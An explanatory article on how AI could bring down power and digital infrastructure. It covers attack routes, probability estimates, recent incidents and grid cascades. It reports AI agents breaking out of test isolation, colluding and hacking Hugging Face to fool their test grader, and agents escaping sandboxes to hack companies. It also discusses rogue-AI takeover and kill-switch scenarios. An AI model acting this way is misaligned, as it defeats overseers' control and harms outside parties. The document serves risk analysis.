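# Recovering from an AI-caused collapse of digital infrastructure

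## What is a collapse of digital infrastructure, and how could AI cause one?

A collapse of digital infrastructure is a failure of electricity, communications and computing networks so widespread or prolonged that the services people depend on stop and ordinary repair crews cannot quickly restore them. A failure in one network often spreads to another because the networks depend on each other, which engineers call interdependency. For example, telephone exchanges run on electricity, and grid operators use telephone and data lines to monitor the grid. "Networked infrastructure" means power, communications, computing and the services people control through them, considered as one connected system.

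Storms, worn-out equipment and software errors have brought down parts of the world's digital infrastructure. AI has not yet caused a collapse, but it could. For example, a government or criminal group could use AI in an attack, or an AI system could escape human control. People who want to reduce the danger can spend money on preventing a collapse, or on getting through one and rebuilding afterwards.

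### Grids, control systems and cloud services

A power grid carries electricity from power plants to homes and businesses. Plants send it out at high voltage to reduce losses over long distances, and substations switch, protect and condition the flow, according to the US EPA's guide *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*. Supply and demand have to balance constantly, so operators monitor and adjust the grid in real time, according to the Department of Energy's *Electricity* page. Knake counted 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations in the American grid in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a Council on Foreign Relations memorandum from about 2017.

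Control systems do much of the adjusting. A sensor measures something, such as the voltage on a line or the pressure in a pipe, and a computer compares the reading with a target and sends a command to a breaker, valve or pump. Computers that do this are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) that stores and moves information in an office. Because OT controls physical equipment, a fault in it can wreck a turbine or kill someone. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists ways OT can go wrong. For example, an intruder might change an alarm threshold, or feed operators false readings so that they take the wrong action.

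Operational technology (OT) used to be fairly safe from outsiders because it was separate from other networks and ran on specialised equipment. Companies have since connected it to their business systems and given staff remote access, and it now uses much the same computers and network protocols as an office does. NIST warns that these changes leave it far less isolated. Many of the older machines were also designed with little thought for security, and Knake notes that their owners cannot update them.

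A data centre is a building full of computers, with its own cooling, network links and backup power. A cloud service rents out those computers over the internet. A bank or an airline that uses a cloud service keeps its programs and records on the provider's computers, which is cheaper and usually more reliable than running its own. But a few large providers serve many customers, and when one of these providers fails, otherwise unrelated businesses stop working at the same time.

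### Four sizes of collapse

In the smallest kind of collapse, a single organisation loses its systems while everything around it keeps working. *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (Kott and Linkov, 2021) describes a large health services company hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays. Staff had to handle data by hand for a considerable time.

The next case is an outage that lasts for days in one region. An accidental blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in North America, some for as long as four days. Knake estimates the economic loss at $4 billion to $10 billion.

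A collapse that affects one country for weeks is a much larger event, and the examples are hypothetical. The insurance market Lloyd's of London imagined an attack on generators in the eastern United States that leaves 93 million people without power and costs $243 billion. The attackers in this scenario need to knock out only a tenth of the generators they target. Knake thought that a major attack could leave most places dark for days and some for several weeks. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), Matthew van der Merwe estimated that doing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be at the lower edge of this size, and roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record.

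The gap is easier to picture in person-days of outage, where one person-day is one person without power for one day. GovAI's blackout comes to about 700 million person-days. Dividing that by 10,000 suggests that the worst cyberattack on a grid so far caused about 70,000. The 2003 blackout caused at most 200 million, since many people got their power back early, but even a fraction of that is far more than any attacker has caused.

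The largest collapses would affect many countries for months or longer. At the extreme, electricity would fail so widely and for so long that factories, fuel production and mechanised farming would stop, a condition known as loss of industry. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about the opening of such a crisis, built by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. Current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, cyberattacks on vehicles, drones, water and power systems kill 26 people in Los Angeles, and attacks also occur in other countries. A week later, the players learn that AI agents nobody controls are responsible, and have spread through systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The exercise ends there, so it doesn't show how long the damage would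 last.

No cyberattack has blacked out a country for weeks, let alone many countries for months. Everything written about events of that scale, including how people would recover, is based on scenarios, smaller attacks, and disasters with other causes.

### Four routes from AI to collapse

**People attack with AI's help.** Taking down a grid is slow, skilled work. Knake describes attackers spending many months or even years researching their target, tricking an employee into letting them onto the business network, working their way across to the control systems, and building tools to disable particular equipment. GovAI looked at two ways attackers could do $100 billion of damage: physically destroying critical equipment, or triggering and sustaining a cascading failure, in which each part that stops overloads or disables others. In both cases, it found that the hard part was coordinating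 many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical obstacle. AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision could do some of that work. Attackers have already started using AI for smaller jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites AI companies' findings that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series also includes a risk model for worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, which attackers might write with AI and use to damage data.

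**An AI outside human control attacks or seizes systems.** Loss of control, in the strong sense, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots twelve scenarios from the literature, including milder ones, by severity and persistence, and sorts them into three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, suggests that the worst case would require an AI with deep connections to important systems, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and goals that led it to threaten people on a large scale. An AI that runs in data centres also needs electricity, which gives it a reason to take over a grid and keep it going, though for the people who lost control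 of the grid the result might be much like a blackout.

**Faulty, widely copied or over-trusted AI causes an accident.** The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* lists misconfiguration and over-reliance on automation among the risks when organisations badly install AI meant to improve their security. A single flaw can do more damage when a model is widely copied, because thousands of customers may run it. Bengio and colleagues point out that when anyone can download a model, others build its flaws into their own products, and the original developers cannot make them install a fix. Knake thinks control equipment is so fragile that an intruder who only means to look around could break something by accident. An AI agent given too much access for a legitimate task could presumably do the same. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes increasingly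 autonomous agents becoming part of complex economic and technical systems, so the opportunities for such accidents are growing.

**People shut the networks down themselves to stop an AI.** A company can switch off a server, but a powerful AI runs across many computers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) concludes that no single switch would turn it off. A government facing a dangerous AI might therefore resort to cruder measures, and Vermeer examined two. The first is to shut down the global internet by interfering with the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, or by physically disconnecting key equipment. He judged that this would badly disrupt essential services and probably still not work completely. The second is to detonate nuclear warheads at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics on the ground.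 Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Power lines are exposed to the pulse, but ordinary building materials weaken it and large computing facilities may have especially good shielding, so people might lose their electricity while much of the AI's hardware stayed intact.

These routes can be hard to tell apart during a crisis. The RAND players did not know at first who had attacked. They wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but needed its help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. One route can also lead to another. The same players considered shutting down vehicles, robots and infrastructure to contain the agents, and asked which systems they could switch off without switching off everything.

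### Prevention, response and resilience

Prevention means making the triggering event less likely. It includes alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), limits on who can use powerful models, and cyber defence. Response is what people do during the event, such as tracing the attack, isolating infected machines and deciding what to disconnect. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going through a shock and to restore the rest afterwards.

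Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into four functions:

- **Resist:** reduce the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs. A utility can require a second proof of identity, as well as a password, from anyone who logs in to its network.
- **Absorb:** keep critical functions running during the shock. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed much of the internet equipment in lower Manhattan and disabled an exchange that handled 70 percent of transatlantic traffic. Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling social resilience*, report that global routing was back to normal within hours, because spare routes existed and traffic could switch to them.
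- **Recover:** restore normal function. A company can rebuild its computers from backup copies that it keeps offline, where an attacker cannot reach them. After hackers cut power in parts of Ukraine in 2015, operators limited the damage by going back to manual control, an option that Knake says many American utilities would find difficult.
- **Adapt:** change the system so that the next shock does less harm. A utility might replace some of its software with hardwired circuits that nobody can alter from a distance.

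The boundary between resilience and prevention is blurry. A login check counts as prevention because it makes an attack less likely, but the report also lists it as a resilience measure under "resist". Kott and Linkov would not count it as resilience. For them, cyber resilience starts from the assumption that an attack will succeed and concerns what happens next, and they complain that most mechanisms promoted as resilience only harden the system. Their narrower usage is more helpful for dividing a budget, because otherwise the same firewall can be counted under both prevention and resilience.

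Schweitzer and colleagues caution that infrastructure does not "recover" by itself, because people have to rebuild it and need to be able to get to work. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff away. They found little concrete evidence on how well particular measures would perform in a shock that involves AI, and they drew their own examples from older hazards.

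### The resilience curve

Engineers compare failures that unfold differently by graphing how much of its normal function a system delivers over time, for instance the share of customers with power. The line starts at 100 percent, drops when the shock hits, and climbs as repairs proceed. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the idea to work by Bruneau and colleagues in 2003 on how communities withstand earthquakes.

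The measure of harm is the area between the actual line and the line that the system would have followed without the shock. If Q(t) is the function delivered at time t, and T is the end of the period under study, then

harm = ∫₀ᵀ [Q_ideal(t) − Q(t)] dt

*Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) describes this quantity as "aggregate harm". Kott and Linkov instead propose dividing the area under the line by what that area would have been at full function, so a system that never loses any function scores 1.

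In the original version of the curve, function falls suddenly and recovers at a steady rate, so the area representing lost function is a triangle. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) describes a later version, the trapezoid, which adds a flat stretch at the bottom. The trapezoid suits cases where repair cannot start at once, perhaps because crews are still looking for the malware.

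Suppose an attack cuts off power to a whole city of one million people, and power returns steadily over four days. The loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 1 × 4, or two days of full service, which for this city means two million person-days. Now suppose a failure cuts the city's supply by only 40 percent, but the shortfall lasts ten days before a steady five-day repair. The loss is 0.4 × 10 for the first ten days plus ½ × 0.4 × 5 for the repair, which makes five days of full service, or five million person-days. The partial outage therefore causes two and a half times the loss of the total one.

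The depth of the drop in the curve shows how well the system absorbed the shock, and the slope of the climb shows how fast it recovered (*Do we practice what we preach?*, 2024). The area combines the two. Backup generators make the drop shallower, while spare parts and trained crews make the climb steeper.

The area does not show that some lost days are worse than others. Four one-day blackouts have the same area as one four-day blackout. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can get through each one-day blackout if it refills its tanks in between, but in the four-day blackout it loses power on the third day.

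## How likely is AI to cause a collapse of this size?

Nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, because there are none. Researchers have instead worked out what an attack of this size would require and asked whether AI makes it easier. Most of their work is about people using AI to attack a power grid. There is much less evidence about accidents and about AI systems acting on their own.

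### What a $100 billion blackout would take

Matthew van der Merwe's paper for GovAI describes a blackout that would leave around 100 million people without power for a week and cost $100 billion, or about $143 per person per day. That figure looks reasonable. The American economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, and a blackout would stop much of that, though some businesses have generators and others would catch up afterwards. The 2003 blackout suggests a similar cost. If the 50 million people affected lost power for an average of one day, Knake's estimate of $4 billion to $10 billion comes to $80 to $200 per person per day.

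No cyberattack has come close to causing a collapse of this size. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours, or tens of thousands of person-days. That fits the 10,000-fold gap that van der Merwe found.

Attackers would probably find it harder to keep the power off for a week than to cut it off for 100 million people. A cascading failure can black out millions of homes without an attacker touching the equipment that serves them, but operators can usually restore most of an undamaged grid within a day or two. To prolong the outage, attackers would have to wreck equipment that takes months to replace or repeatedly disrupt the restoration.

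Either way, they would run into the limit that van der Merwe identified, which is the difficulty of coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Utilities have different networks, equipment and staff, so each one needs a team to break in, learn how it works, stay hidden and be ready to act at the same time as the other teams. If each break-in had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone who warns the whole industry, the chance that at least one of 100 break-ins raises the alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

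### Why a smaller attack may be a better warning line

AI companies use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which they promise to add safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises existing thresholds because companies' typically lack a specific threat model and governments' are vague. GovAI considers a $100 billion grid attack a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed at that scenario, even though it is specific.

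One reason is that an AI able to guide unskilled people through such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, so a safeguard triggered only by this ability would come too late. The other reason is that the most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack. It is unclear how making it easier for them would affect the risk, because fear of retaliation holds them back more than lack of skill does.

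Van der Merwe suggests that attacks costing $10 billion may give more useful thresholds, since they look qualitatively easier. At the same cost per person-day, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days, or 10 million people without power for a week. That is still about 1,000 times the record for a grid cyberattack. But hackers have done that much damage by other means. NotPetya, a program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, erased data at companies around the world and cost more than $10 billion by the US government's estimate.

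Other models of grid attacks also involve smaller blackouts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a top-tier state team preparing to cut power to about a million American customers during a future crisis. If each customer is a household of two or three people, the blackout would have to last about a month to reach 70 million person-days. Centrii, which assesses cyber risk for energy firms, modelled an attack on the batteries that support the Texas grid and estimated the damage at $12 billion to $65 billion, according to Batteries International. Centrii has a commercial interest in the risk appearing large, so its estimate deserves some caution.

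### How the problem looked in 2024

A 2024 threat model, written during a two-week research sprint, examined the same $100 billion question from an engineering perspective. It started from the Lloyd's scenario, in which attackers damage about 50 generators in the eastern United States. Its author doubted that this would cause a blackout lasting weeks. Undamaged plants could restart within about a day and reserves would cover some of the loss, so roughly 90 percent of service would return within 24 hours. To keep half the power off for longer, attackers would have to damage 50 to 60 percent of the region's generating capacity, or about 400 generators.

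Fear might prolong a blackout even if there were less physical damage. If the grid failed again just as power was returning, operators might refuse to reconnect anything until investigators had checked every plant. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, took a similar precaution in 2021 after ransomware infected its business computers. The malware never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company kept the pipeline shut for six days because it could not tell how exposed the controls were. How long an outage lasts therefore depends partly on how quickly operators can work out which machines they can trust.

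The 2024 model and the GovAI paper agree that the attack would require access to a great many sites, but they were written at very different stages of AI development. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 2.5 percent of professional-level challenges in the company's hacking tests. The 2024 model concluded that AI gave attackers useful help but did not yet change the odds much. Its guess for the probability of a $100 billion attack was 0.1 to 1 percent a year, and it warned that progress in AI could raise that number quickly.

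### Can AI agents do the coordinating?

The RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and they cannot assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts. A government needs years to train another hundred specialists, but it can run another hundred copies of an agent as soon as it has the computers.

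The agents have become much more skilled. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

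Restricting one model only delays public access to similar capabilities. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were 6-7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. If the gap holds, a model about as capable as Mythos Preview should be available to anyone around the end of 2026, or somewhat later because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the trend.

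Attackers don't need the best model. According to Taiwanese researchers cited by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI can launch more than twice as many attacks as before. They mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is less capable than its rivals but cheap to run and less likely to refuse requests.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a change during 2025 from AI that assisted individual hackers to AI agents that carried out multi-stage attacks themselves. In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks involving AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four of the attacks succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. Breaking into an operator's computers is only the first step in causing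 a blackout, but it used to require skilled people.

AI agents have coordinated an attack that no human ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for a way to fool the system that graded their tests. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they had found a way to exchange messages. The Center for AI Safety reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. They divided it into eight workstreams and assigned tasks to avoid duplicating work, though some got in each other's way.

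That much organisation weakens the idea that only a large human institution could manage an attack on hundreds of sites. But the agents attacked one technology company. A grid attack would involve many owners and physical equipment, and the agents would have to predict how the whole grid would react. They would also need to be more careful. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that even a low success rate is worthwhile for criminals who can make vast numbers of attempts, but for somebody preparing a simultaneous blackout, a clumsy failure at one utility could warn the others.

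AI seems to be removing the need for staff faster than the other obstacles to a coordinated attack. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Axios, 2026) cites experts who say AI cuts the time and expertise needed to study unfamiliar equipment. Attackers might once have needed to obtain industrial devices or pore over their manuals, according to Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks. Even with AI, attackers still can't be certain what will happen when dozens of those devices misbehave together.

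### What recent attacks actually did

In Poland on 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, analyses the data-wiping malware they used. The attack disrupted communications at the sites but did not interrupt electricity generation or heat supply, according to Paganini's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (2026).

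In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that a smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents, had fared worse. The attack there shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute the activity to a different group with moderate confidence, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Investigators have not established that AI played a significant part.

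In July 2026, a cyberattack shut a British power plant for four days. The Telegraph first reported the attack and blamed hackers linked to Iran. A minister confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" without naming the plant, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. The government told The Irish Times (2026) that the wider energy system was never at risk. It has not said how the attackers got in, so AI involvement is not established in this case either.

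In summer 2026, attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, at US water utilities. The attacks affected more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, and US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, 2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, later counted more than 100 exposed systems that attackers had targeted in July (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026).

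The attacks had local effects. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public warning, mentions flooding and loss of water pressure. CISA (2026) adds that some utilities told people to boil their water and had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period. In late August, CISA still judged that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

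The official evidence connecting these attacks to AI is weak, although several news reports make the connection. Neither of the July warnings mentions AI, and the FBI had seen the attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers. On 19 August, NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. The agencies described that activity as reconnaissance and the development of new capabilities. So AI-written tools were aimed at American infrastructure that summer, but nobody has shown that they caused the pressure losses and floods in July.

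The water attacks are still relevant to the coordination problem because they had more than 100 targets, which is within the range that GovAI thinks a $100 billion grid attack would require. In an analysis summarised by the Center for AI Safety, the Foundation for American Innovation argues that AI could make such campaigns common, because automation makes it practical to attack many small water plants in parallel, even though no single one is worth a skilled hacker's time.

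The July attacks were easy to carry out, however. SecureWorld describes controllers that utilities had connected directly to the internet, often with default or weak passwords. The attackers also didn't need the plants to fail together, because each utility they disrupted was a small success on its own. A grid attack that reaches only half its targets may cause just a few hours of disruption.

### Who would want to cause a collapse?

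States have the most capable hackers but also a lot to lose. Chinese hackers have broken into American energy systems without causing any outages, apparently to prepare for a future conflict, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. The state team in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also plans a limited attack, meant to cause billions of dollars in losses and shake public confidence but stay below the level that would make retaliation certain.

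War weakens that restraint. CSIS notes that US Cyber Command reportedly switched power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026 during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, and GovAI says its argument about restraint applies only outside active conflict. Secrecy might weaken it too, because a government that expects to escape blame has less reason to hold back. Poland's national response team and two security companies disagree about which group attacked the Polish sites. Hiding responsibility for a week-long national blackout would be much harder, since the victim would put enormous effort into finding the attacker.

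The threat of retaliation deters criminals and terrorists less than it deters states. Most criminals want money, and a national blackout would bring them more attention than income. But the Colonial Pipeline attack shows that they can still cause infrastructure to shut down while pursuing a ransom. As AI makes attacks cheaper, more groups will be able to attempt serious ones, including some groups that want destruction. This probably adds more risk than AI making the strongest states more capable, since they have had skilled teams for years.

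### Does AI help defenders as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was meant to give them a head start. The Center for AI Safety thinks AI currently helps attackers more, because they can search thousands of systems for one weakness while defenders have to repair devices one at a time. The imbalance is likely to be worse for operational technology, because an office can update its laptops overnight, but a water utility may have controllers that it cannot update at all or cannot switch off without interrupting the supply.

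Money and procedure also slow defenders down. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo told Axios that attackers move faster than organisations with yearly budgets and lawmakers who take several years to act. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cyber defences at water utilities, then withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The American grid is also growing to supply AI data centres, which gives attackers more equipment to attack, a senior energy official said in McDonnell (2026), *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*.

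Many useful defences don't need AI, though. The government's main advice after the July attacks was to take controllers off the public internet and set proper passwords. The FBI and EPA also said the harm to each utility depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual operation. A utility that can do this loses less, even when the attacker has better AI.

Another reason to doubt the largest damage estimates is that people can often reverse the effects of a cyberattack, which is rarely true of hurricane damage such as torn-down power lines (Johansmeyer, 2025). Attackers who want months of disruption therefore have to cause physical damage or keep beating defenders who now know they are there.

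### Accidents and AI acting alone

The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can hack a real company when nobody has told them to. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic found similar cases, in which its own agents reached the internet from supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies. None of these incidents is known to have stopped power, water or communications, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about their tests. The incidents are evidence that AI systems can escape controls and attack computers, but not that they would bring down a power grid.

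Paul Nakasone, who used to run the NSA and Cyber Command, told Axios that a group with a second-rate model might lose control of its agents, which would then attack infrastructure. He expected them to hit something poorly protected, such as water or food supply. This is only one person's scenario, but it is plausible, and the July attacks suggest that such agents would have found many systems easy to break into.

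To judge how likely faulty AI is to break infrastructure by mistake, researchers mostly have to rely on evidence from ordinary software failures, which have stopped services worldwide without any attacker. Nobody has measured how often AI agents make dangerous errors in live control rooms, so no estimate of the overall risk includes that rate, though it could become important as utilities give agents more access. Estimates also leave out the chance of a deliberate shutdown to contain an AI, which has never happened on a national scale.

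### What can anyone say about the annual probability?

The historical record sets only a loose upper limit on the annual probability of a grid attack costing $100 billion. None has occurred in the roughly eleven years since the 2015 grid attack in Ukraine. If the probability had been 24 percent a year, the chance of eleven years without one would have been about 5 percent (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). Very high probabilities are therefore unlikely, but the record is consistent with both 0.1 percent and 5 percent a year. It also mostly reflects attackers who did not have AI agents.

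Expert judgement covers some of what history cannot, but experts may be answering different questions. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that attacks involving AI already exceed the survey's catastrophic level of $20 billion a year worldwide. That total would come from many separate attacks and could keep rising for years without a national blackout.

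The 2024 guess of 0.1 to 1 percent a year at least concerns the right kind of event. Over ten years, that is roughly 1 to 10 percent. But the guess comes from one analyst, predates the advances of 2025 and 2026, and covers only attacks on the American grid. Including other countries, accidents and AI acting alone would raise the total by an unknown amount.

A forecaster could break the problem into three parts: whether someone is able to mount the attack, whether they choose to, and whether they succeed in keeping the power off. If the chances in a given year were, for illustration, 50 percent, 2 percent and 20 percent, the combined chance would be 0.2 percent. If AI made the ability certain, the combined chance would only double, to 0.4 percent. A war that raised the chance of someone choosing to attack from 2 to 20 percent would increase it tenfold, to 2 percent. The evidence from 2026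 is mainly about ability, which may be the least important of the three parts for the strongest states and the most important for everyone else.

The probability seems to be rising, and a $10 billion attack seems more likely than a $100 billion one. The evidence is compatible with an annual probability of anywhere from 0.1% to a few percent for the larger attack. Attacks that force a small power station offline or leave a town boiling its water are much easier to forecast, since dozens of utilities dealt with them in July 2026 alone.

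## How does one fault black out a whole power grid?

A cascading failure on a grid starts when a line or power plant disconnects and the others have to carry its share of the power. If that is more than they can safely handle, they disconnect too. Most faults stop at the first disconnection, and it is hard to predict which ones will spread.

### Frequency, voltage and protection

Power plants have to produce electricity at the moment people use it, because batteries can store only a small share of what a large grid needs. Grids mostly carry alternating current, which repeatedly switches direction. Its frequency, the number of full cycles per second, is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. The frequency depends on how fast the generators spin, and all the large generators on a connected grid spin in step. If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators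 slow down and the frequency falls, and if they draw less, it rises.

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through wires. Frequency is normally almost identical across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place. To hold voltage steady, operators need reactive power, the energy that builds up magnetic and electric fields in equipment such as motors and transformers. Reactive power does not travel far on a busy grid, so each area needs its own sources, such as generators and capacitors.

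Too much current can melt a line, high voltage can cause dangerous electric arcs, and large swings in frequency can break turbine blades, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Relays therefore monitor the grid and automatically disconnect, or "trip", equipment that is in danger. Tripping a generator makes a power shortage worse, but it protects the machine. This is one reason most cascades cause outages of hours or days rather than months.

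Operators also follow the "N-1" rule, which requires a grid to keep running if it suddenly loses its most important line or generator at any time. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to adjust the grid so that it could survive another one.

### Three ways a cascade spreads

In the simplest cascade, the failure of one power line overloads the others. Suppose three parallel lines supply a city. Each has a limit of 100 megawatts (MW) and carries 70, so the city receives 210. If a fault trips one line, its 70 MW shifts to the other two, which then carry 105 each and are over their limit. Once either of them fails, the last line would have to carry all 210 MW, so it fails too and the city loses all its power.

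Operators could have prevented this by following the N-1 rule. Two lines can carry at most 200 MW, so the three lines should never have carried more than about 66 MW each. Even after the first line tripped, operators could have prevented the blackout by cutting 10 MW of demand, less than 5 percent of the city's total.

The time available to respond to an overload ranges from seconds to many minutes. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and it may take many minutes to touch a tree. In 2003, one line in Ohio carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal load for about 20 minutes before it tripped. But a relay that reacts to the heavy flow itself can trip a line almost at once. In November 1965, a relay disconnected one of five lines that carried power from an Ontario plant towards Toronto. The other four tripped within 2.5 seconds, and the blackout that followed affected 30 million people.

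Falling frequency can also cause a cascade. Suppose an area needs 1,000 MW but has only nine plants that produce 100 MW each. Frequency drops, and one plant disconnects to protect its turbine. The shortage doubles from 100 MW to 200 MW, so frequency drops faster and other plants disconnect.

The third way is runaway voltage. When voltage falls, capacitors supply less reactive power, which makes the voltage fall further until lines and generators trip. This happened around Boise, Idaho, on 2 July 1996, after a line sagged into a tree and a relay wrongly tripped the line next to it. Voltage can also rise uncontrollably, as in the Iberian blackout of 2025.

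### The Northeast blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. One of its power plants had tripped at 13:31 and voltages were low, but the grid could still have survived the loss of any one line. The table is based on the Task Force's timeline.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | None of FirstEnergy's own major lines has failed | The alarm software stops working, and the operators don't realise it |
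| 14:27 | The Star-South Canton line trips and reconnects itself | A neighbouring utility phones about it at 14:32, but the operators have had no alarm |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | No major change | The main alarm server fails, then its backup; technicians know, but don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips at 44 percent of its rated load | The operators don't notice |
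| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line touches a tree and trips at 88 percent | Power plants phone to report strange readings |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton touches a tree again and trips for good | A minute later, an operator tells technicians that the computers aren't updating |
| 15:39 to 15:59 | Twelve smaller lines around Akron and Canton trip | At about 15:45, a supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
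| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis-Star line trips | The operators have not cut any demand |
| 16:10:36 to 16:13 | Lines and power plants trip across eight states and Ontario | Nobody has time to act |

The alarm program had stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen.

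FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting accurate measurements throughout. If the operators had known about the fault, they could have checked the readings by hand. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong, and for over an hour they discounted phone calls that contradicted their screens. The regional coordinator, which was supposed to provide a second check, had trouble with its own analysis software until 15:41.

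The loss of the Sammis-Star line was the turning point. Its relay divided voltage by current, and a low result normally indicates a short circuit. Heavy current and weak voltage produced a low result without a short circuit, so the relay tripped a line that the region badly needed. Relays with similar settings tripped 13 more important lines in the next five minutes.

At 16:10:38, northern Ohio lost its last major link to Pennsylvania. Power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit now had to take the long way around Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from a few hundred megawatts to 3,700. That surge tripped more lines, and within seven seconds the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, and about 50 million people were in the affected area.

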